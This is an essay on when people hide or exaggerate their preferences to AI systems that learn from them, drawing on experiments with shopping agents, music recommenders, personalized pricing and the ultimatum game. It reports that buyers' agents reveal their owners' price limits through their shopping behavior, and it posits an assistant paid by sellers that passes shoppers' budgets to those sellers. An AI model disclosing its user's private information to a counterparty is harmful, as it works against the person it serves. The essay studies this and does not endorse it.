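Shoppers can now have an AI agent handle an entire purchase. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) studies what happens to the secret of the most a buyer would pay when an agent talks to the seller for him. The buyer tells the agent about himself so that it will shop well, rather than trying to hide from it, and the seller learns his maximum price from how the agent shops.

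In the experiment, one language model acted as a buyer's agent and shopped for wireless headphones in conversations of up to four turns with a seller's agent. Some buyer's agents received a description of their owner but no price. One owner, for instance, was a mid-career consultant who travels a lot and wants strong noise cancellation for long flights. Others received only a budget and strict orders to keep it secret. Alavi and Nozari tested six levels of willingness to pay, from $50 to $500, and ran 60 conversations for each level and each kind of instruction, 720 in all. Another model then read each conversation, without seeing the product catalog, and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

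They measured how far the estimate rose when the buyer's true limit rose:

| What the buyer's agent knew, and what the estimating model read | Rise in the estimate per extra $100 of true limit |
|---|---|
| A description of the owner | $100 |
| A description without any financial vocabulary | $85 |
| A description, with personal details deleted from the conversation afterwards | $93 |
| A secret budget and no description | $21 |

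Individual estimates were less exact than the first row suggests. They missed the true limit by an average of $48 when the agent had a description and $92 when it had a secret budget. Always guessing $175 would have missed by about $117. So the agents with a secret budget hid most but not all of the information about it, and the agents with a description revealed a lot about the limit even though they had no number to hide.

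Deleting the personal details made so little difference because the seller could still learn about the buyer from the agent's behavior. An agent shopping for an audiophile asks about sound quality, and one shopping for somebody on a tight budget carefully weighs a $40 difference between two models. Alavi and Nozari call this tendency to behave as the owner would *role coherence*. They argue that telling the agent to be discreet can't solve the problem, because it reveals these things without disobeying any instruction.

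The experiment probably overstates how well a seller could estimate what real people would pay, because it included no real shoppers. Alavi and Nozari wrote a description to suggest each level of willingness to pay, and the estimating model recovered those levels. This shows that language models' estimates match researchers' assumptions about who buys $500 headphones. A real graduate student may love music and spend far more than his description suggests, and a model that relied on the description would underestimate what he would pay. Many shoppers would also give their agent both a description and a budget, which falls between the two kinds of instruction in the main comparison.

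Even so, the result means that the shopper's usual defenses work less well. Refusing a good price or deleting cookies only stops a seller from learning from his purchase history. A seller that can read an agent's conversation doesn't need that history, because it learns about the shopper before his first purchase.

It also no longer has to offer him a low price to learn how much he values coffee. In the two-month example, a customer who valued coffee at 0.8 gained 0.7 in total, mostly because the store started with a low price to get keen customers to buy. A store that could infer the 0.8 exactly from the first conversation would charge him 0.8 both times and leave him no gain, unless the law banned personal prices. If its estimates had errors like those in the experiment, it would have to charge less, because a price even slightly above his limit would lose the sale.

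The buyer can still hide, but only when he briefs the agent. If the consultant claims to be a student with little money, the agent may bargain like one, but it may also overlook the noise cancellation he needs. Alavi and Nozari suggest putting an anonymous intermediary between buyer and seller, rotating the profiles that agents use, or aggregating across buyers, and they acknowledge that each makes the service less personal. Giving the agent only a secret budget already protects him fairly well, but the agent then asks every buyer the same general questions.

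## When should we expect people to hide their preferences from an AI?

The consultant who tells his shopping agent that he is a poor student may get a lower price but may also end up with headphones he doesn't want. The able pieceworker makes a similar trade when he produces 50 units instead of 100. Both give something up now to avoid worse terms later, so we can ask when the trade is worth making.

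### A rule for hiding

A person hides when

cost of pretending today < later loss from being known × w × m × s × a

where the four letters stand for fractions between 0 and 1:

- w is the weight he gives to the future.
- m is the chance that he will meet the same learner again, or another one that has its records.
- s is the share of the learner's estimate that rests on his own actions.
- a is how much of the link between his actions and his later terms he sees.

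This rule is a synthesis of the economics and the AI research, and nobody has proved or tested it as a whole. In the simple two-stage example, pretending cost the able worker 12.5, and being known cost him 25 later. The rule then gives these results:

| The worker's situation | Later loss, as it counts today | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| All four fractions are 1 | 25 | Hides |
| His later fee rests equally on the output of four workers | 6.25 | Reveals |
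| He is as likely to leave as to stay | 12.5 | Is indifferent |
| Each of the four fractions is 0.84 | 12.4 | Reveals |

The worker in the last row is fairly patient, will probably stay, mostly determines his own fee and understands most of what will happen. He still doesn't hide his preferences, because the small shortfalls in these four factors together halve the loss from revealing them.

Competition reduces the loss, because a firm that has to match a rival's offer can't take the full 25. If the learner uses what it learns to help him, he loses nothing. He may then have a reason to exaggerate his preferences, if a stronger signal gets him more of what he wants.

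People can hide a little, though the rule treats hiding as all or nothing. Suppose workers come in every degree of ability, and the firm takes each one's output at face value. If K is the product of the four fractions, the most able worker does best by making 50K units fewer than the 100 he would make if he hid nothing. When K is one quarter, he makes 87.5 units. Smaller fractions therefore reduce how much he hides, but he still hides some.

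I trust the fourth fraction least. Under the rule, a worker who sees 60 percent of the loss in the first row hides as fully as one who sees all of it. But in Abeler and colleagues' model of the clicking experiment, people with the complex contract kept working at nearly full effort until they saw about 85 percent of the loss. An average can also mislead. If half the workers see the whole loss and the other half see none of it, half of them will hide, although a worker with the average awareness of 0.5 would be indifferent. So it is safer to estimate how many people see the link clearly than how much of it a typical person sees.

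### A video recommender

Suppose a viewer would get 1 unit of pleasure from a cat video, but expects that clicking on it would bring him so many more that he would lose 3 units later if recommendations depended only on his own clicks. Half of the recommendation depends instead on what similar viewers watch, which halves the loss from his click, and he values future units at 0.9 of present ones. If he is sure to come back, the later loss counts as 1.35 units today, so he skips the video. If there is only an even chance that he comes back, it counts as about 0.68, so he watches.

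Most of what a viewer reveals gets him better videos, however, and nobody charges him more for revealing it. We should expect him to send more and stronger signals than he would if they didn't affect his recommendations. He will hide mainly the things he enjoys but doesn't want more of, particularly when he can open them in a private browser window with little effort. We should expect frequent users to do both first, because they have the most to gain or lose from future recommendations.

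Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested something close to this with a music player they had built. They told half the participants that the player would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end, and told the rest that the study was about what the general population likes. Everyone heard randomly chosen songs, so the recommendations could not cause any difference between the groups.

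Among the 657 people in the final sample, those who expected recommendations clicked "like" or "dislike" 3.6 more times in a five-minute session and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. The increase in likes and dislikes was 4.7 among people who used music recommendation services more than once a week and 1.5 among the rest. Age made no consistent difference.

This fits the prediction that people send more signals, but it doesn't show that the signals were false, since a person who rates more songs may rate each one honestly. However, some participants described lying to the system. One disliked a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more rock, and another avoided liking songs he enjoyed so that his feed wouldn't fill up with similar artists.

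In the second session, Cen and colleagues also told some people that the system relied most on likes, and others that it relied most on listening time. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average and the second 6.4. But people who expected recommendations didn't respond more strongly to this information than people who expected none. They should have responded more strongly if they were all trying to improve their recommendations. Some may have taken the description as an instruction, although the researchers argue that this can't explain most of their results.

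About 47 percent of participants described adapting their behavior on the services they normally use. This figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers, and its results varied widely across ten attempts.

I expect frequent users to give more signals when they know that their behavior shapes their own recommendations. This prediction would be wrong if they gave no more than usual, and if they gave fewer, hiding preferences would matter more here than I expect.

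### A shopping assistant that sellers pay

An assistant that earns its money from sellers may tell them how much a shopper is willing to pay. Suppose he could spend $300 on headphones but says $200. The assistant then leaves out a pair that would have suited him better, and he ends up with one worth $30 less to him. If he had told the truth, sellers would have charged him $60 more. The price follows within minutes, so w and m are both 1. If 80 percent of the sellers' estimate rests on what he says, he should lie if he sees at least five eighths of the link between his answer and the price.

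A shopper can easily see that telling an assistant his budget may affect the price he is offered, but he may not think of prices at all when it asks what films he likes or how often he travels. We should therefore expect shoppers to understate their budgets while talking freely about everything else. We should expect this first from keen buyers who know who pays the assistant, since a shopper who really has only $200 has no larger budget to hide.

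Bó, Chen and Hakimov (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy*, ran an experiment close to this case. They first collected survey answers from 804 Americans, along with the most each would pay for a lottery ticket with a 50 percent chance of winning £5, and used these to build a pricing model. New participants then answered one of two surveys, knowing that a statistical model would set their price for the ticket from their answers. One survey asked about risks, such as investments and amusement park rides, and the other asked them to rate types of film.

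People who answered the risk questions lowered the model's estimate of what they would pay by about 8 pence, or 4 percent. Those who rated films didn't lower it, although film ratings predicted what people would pay almost as well as the risk questions did. The film raters' prices were about 9 pence higher on average.

People were probably trying to influence the price, not just answering risk questions more cautiously because they knew that a lottery was coming. To check this, Bó and colleagues told further groups about the lottery but said that its price was already fixed. The estimates for the risk survey were again lower among people whose answers set the price, although the groups with fixed prices took part about 18 months later.

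People weren't always good at hiding their preferences. Those who answered the risk questions claimed more often that they expected their income to grow a lot, which sounds like a reason to charge them more. This did them no harm only because the pricing model didn't use the answers to that question.

Participants could also pay 10 pence to hide their answers and get a standard price of £1.85. About 31 percent did so after the risk questions and 23 percent after the film ratings. Among those who left their answers visible, only 24 percent got a price no higher than the standard one after the film ratings, compared with 67 percent after the risk questions. People were less likely to hide their answers when they didn't see how those answers could raise their price.

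A company could test the prediction by telling some shoppers that sellers will use their stated budgets to set prices, and others that prices are fixed. The prediction would be wrong if both groups stated the same budgets, or if people disguised their taste in films as much as their budgets.

### A system that learns how staff work

Suppose four technicians each know how to fix an unreliable machine, and their employer's AI learns the fix if any of them writes it down. One technician's silence keeps the fix from the AI only if the other three also stay silent. If each of them independently has a 50% chance of writing it down, the chance that his silence works, s, is 1/8. If he is the only one who knows the fix, s is 1.

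We should therefore expect people to withhold tricks that only they know more often than tricks their colleagues also know. Fewer people will slow down their ordinary work, because that takes daily effort and, as in the warehouse, the consequences are harder to foresee. But if the technician fears for his job, even an eighth of the loss may be enough to keep him quiet. Experienced specialists in companies that have just cut jobs should be the first to hold back, because they have a lot to lose and have seen colleagues laid off.

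Nobody seems to have tested this experimentally, but there is some evidence that workers adapt once they know an algorithm's rule. In their earlier theoretical paper, Cen and colleagues describe Uber drivers who cancel badly paid rides because they have learned that the algorithm doesn't punish frequent cancellations. Bó and colleagues cite a field experiment in which job candidates tried to manipulate their survey answers when an algorithm was involved in hiring. Candidates usually want to look better than they are, though, whereas the technician wants his job to look harder to copy than it is.

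An employer could guarantee some randomly chosen teams that nobody will lose work or pay because of what they document. Outside specialists who don't know which teams have the guarantee could then check what each team left out. If teams that believed the guarantee left out as much as the others, fear of losing work or pay wouldn't explain the gaps. That explanation would also fail if people withheld common knowledge as often as their own tricks.

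### An assistant that divides a shared resource

When an assistant divides something scarce, people gain by seeming to need more of it. Suppose four researchers share 400 hours of computing time a month, and an assistant divides next month's hours in proportion to this month's use. Each needs 100 hours. If one of them leaves a pointless program running for an extra 20 hours, he gets 114 hours next month. He loses almost nothing by doing this, so we should expect him to exaggerate his need.

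A larger group doesn't discourage him. If 40 researchers shared 4,000 hours, the same trick would get him 119 hours. The assistant estimates each person's need from that person's own use, so his s stays close to 1, and his extra hours come out of more people's shares. With a thermostat that averages everyone's preferences, by contrast, each person's influence on the temperature shrinks as the group grows.

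We should expect exaggeration first from people who know how the assistant divides the hours and think they will need more than their share. This prediction would be wrong if people whose use determined their own later share didn't increase their use more than people whose share was fixed.

I found no experiment with an AI assistant that learns its user's preferences. The closest I found is *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), in which 213 people played the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Some participants were told that their choices would train an AI that they would meet in a later session. They rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the other participants did, but about as many offers of $4 to $6.

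People may have done this to get better offers later. But in a second experiment, people also rejected more unfair offers when only others would encounter the AI, giving up money to teach it to be fair to someone else. Their m was zero, so the rule wrongly predicted no change.

However, participants gave up little money. In the first experiment, they received 5 percent of what they earned in one round, chosen at random from 24. Rejecting an offer of $3 cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, or less than a cent on average. We don't know whether they would do the same for strangers if it cost them much more.

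### What distorted behavior does to the estimate

Suppose half of an assistant's 100 shoppers would pay up to $300 for headphones and half would pay up to $200, but 20 of the first group claim that their limit is $200. If the assistant accepts every claim, it estimates an average limit of $230, when the true average is $250.

If the assistant learned that its estimates were $20 too low on average, it could add $20 to each one. That would correct the average, but every individual estimate would be wrong. Honest keen shoppers would appear willing to pay $320, and a seller who charged that would lose them all. The assistant can't correct individual estimates without knowing who is hiding their preferences.

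Exaggeration causes the opposite error. If each of the four researchers runs pointless programs for 20 hours, each still gets 100 hours next month. But the lab then appears to need 480 hours of computing time instead of 400, so its manager might buy another machine.

Distorted behavior can also mislead a company that compares two systems. Cen and colleagues give the example of a new recommendation algorithm that gets more clicks than the old one. Users may prefer it, or they may like its suggestions less and click more to steer it toward something better. A more sophisticated learner doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In Cen and colleagues' theoretical model, a platform that can choose from a wider range of explanations for its users' behavior can end up worse off when the users are strategic.

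### How to test for it

Hiding seldom shows up in a company's ordinary records. The music and lottery experiments tested for it by randomly varying what people knew about the consequences of their actions. A company that copies them should do what it tells each group it will do, using one group's behavior to set that group's later terms and ignoring the other's. Otherwise, people who find out will have good reason to distrust its next promise.

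Both groups in a test for hiding also need to feel equally observed. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), some participants heard that a member of the research team would review how they used an AI's advice. The review didn't affect their pay, but they gave fewer correct answers. When the advice differed from their first answer, participants who didn't expect a review followed it 79 percent of the time, and those who did followed it about 7 percentage points less often. The comparison group should therefore know that the system records them too, but that the record won't affect their terms.

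In Treiman and colleagues' first experiment, participants who trained the AI saw a picture of a webcam in every round, and the others didn't. Some of those who trained the AI may have rejected unfair offers because they felt watched.

To test whether people are hiding their preferences, a company should compare people whose choices have consequences with different people, preferably new users, whose choices don't. Removing the consequences for a while and watching whether the same people change could mislead it. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) found that participants who had trained an AI kept the behavior they had adopted for training when they came back and played again, even though they knew their choices would no longer train anything. A company that saw no such change might conclude that nobody had been hiding, when people had merely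 formed a habit.

If people don't respond, they may not care about the later terms or may not have understood them. To find out which, a company could explain the consequences simply to one group and in the usual roundabout way to another, as Abeler and colleagues did with their two contracts. But more explanation doesn't always help. Bó and colleagues describe an experiment by Hagenbach and Salas in which participants could hide some of their answers from an algorithm designed to predict another answer. Participants who were told how the algorithm worked made worse choices about what to hide.

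A company also needs some measure of what people really want, or it can't tell a lie from an honest signal. Bó and colleagues measured this by asking people who had no reason to lie whether they would buy the lottery ticket at each of a series of prices. They chose 20 of these people at random and carried out one of each person's choices.

To test the rule itself, researchers would have to vary the fractions. For example, they could tell people that the system has a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of keeping their record. In the worker example, with the other fractions at 1, people should reveal themselves at 10 percent and hide at 90. If as many people hid at 10 percent as at 90, the rule would be wrong about m.

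A company that does detect that people are hiding their preferences could switch to a signal they don't know about, but this works only until they find out. Cen and colleagues instead suggest letting users choose among algorithms and give feedback. For example, a viewer with separate settings for work and leisure could watch the cat video in the evening without seeing cat videos all the next day.

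### Where the comparison is weakest

People can't hide preferences they haven't discovered. A tire builder knows roughly how fast he can work, but a viewer may not know whether he would enjoy a documentary about jazz. He may skip it today and watch it next week because his mood has changed or because he has tried jazz in the meantime. Such a change can look like hiding when he is only finding out what he likes. One participant in the music experiment did avoid revealing too much, because "what I like today might not be what I will like tomorrow."

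Many AI systems also have no equivalent of the piece rate or the price of coffee, so a user's loss is harder to measure. The tire builder loses a countable number of dollars, while the viewer has a slightly duller evening. If researchers estimate the viewer's loss only after seeing whether he hid his preferences, they can make the rule fit any result by calling the loss large when he hid them and small when he didn't. They would have to measure it beforehand, for example by asking how much he would pay to keep his feed as it is.

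The third weakness may matter more as people hand their shopping to AI agents. The evidence suggests that most people overlook later consequences, but an agent could read a store's terms, work out next month's prices and refuse today's offer for every customer it serves. Although models in which all buyers look ahead describe real shoppers poorly, they might then describe the market quite well, and keeping purchase records could hurt the store.

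An agent that can work out when to hide its owner's preferences may still be bad at hiding them. In Alavi and Nozari's paper, buyers' agents revealed roughly what their owners would pay by shopping as those owners would. The paper also mentions research in which buyers' agents negotiated with other agents, performed very unevenly and sometimes overspent. The seller can use an agent too, which may expect a bluff and hold out for the higher price.
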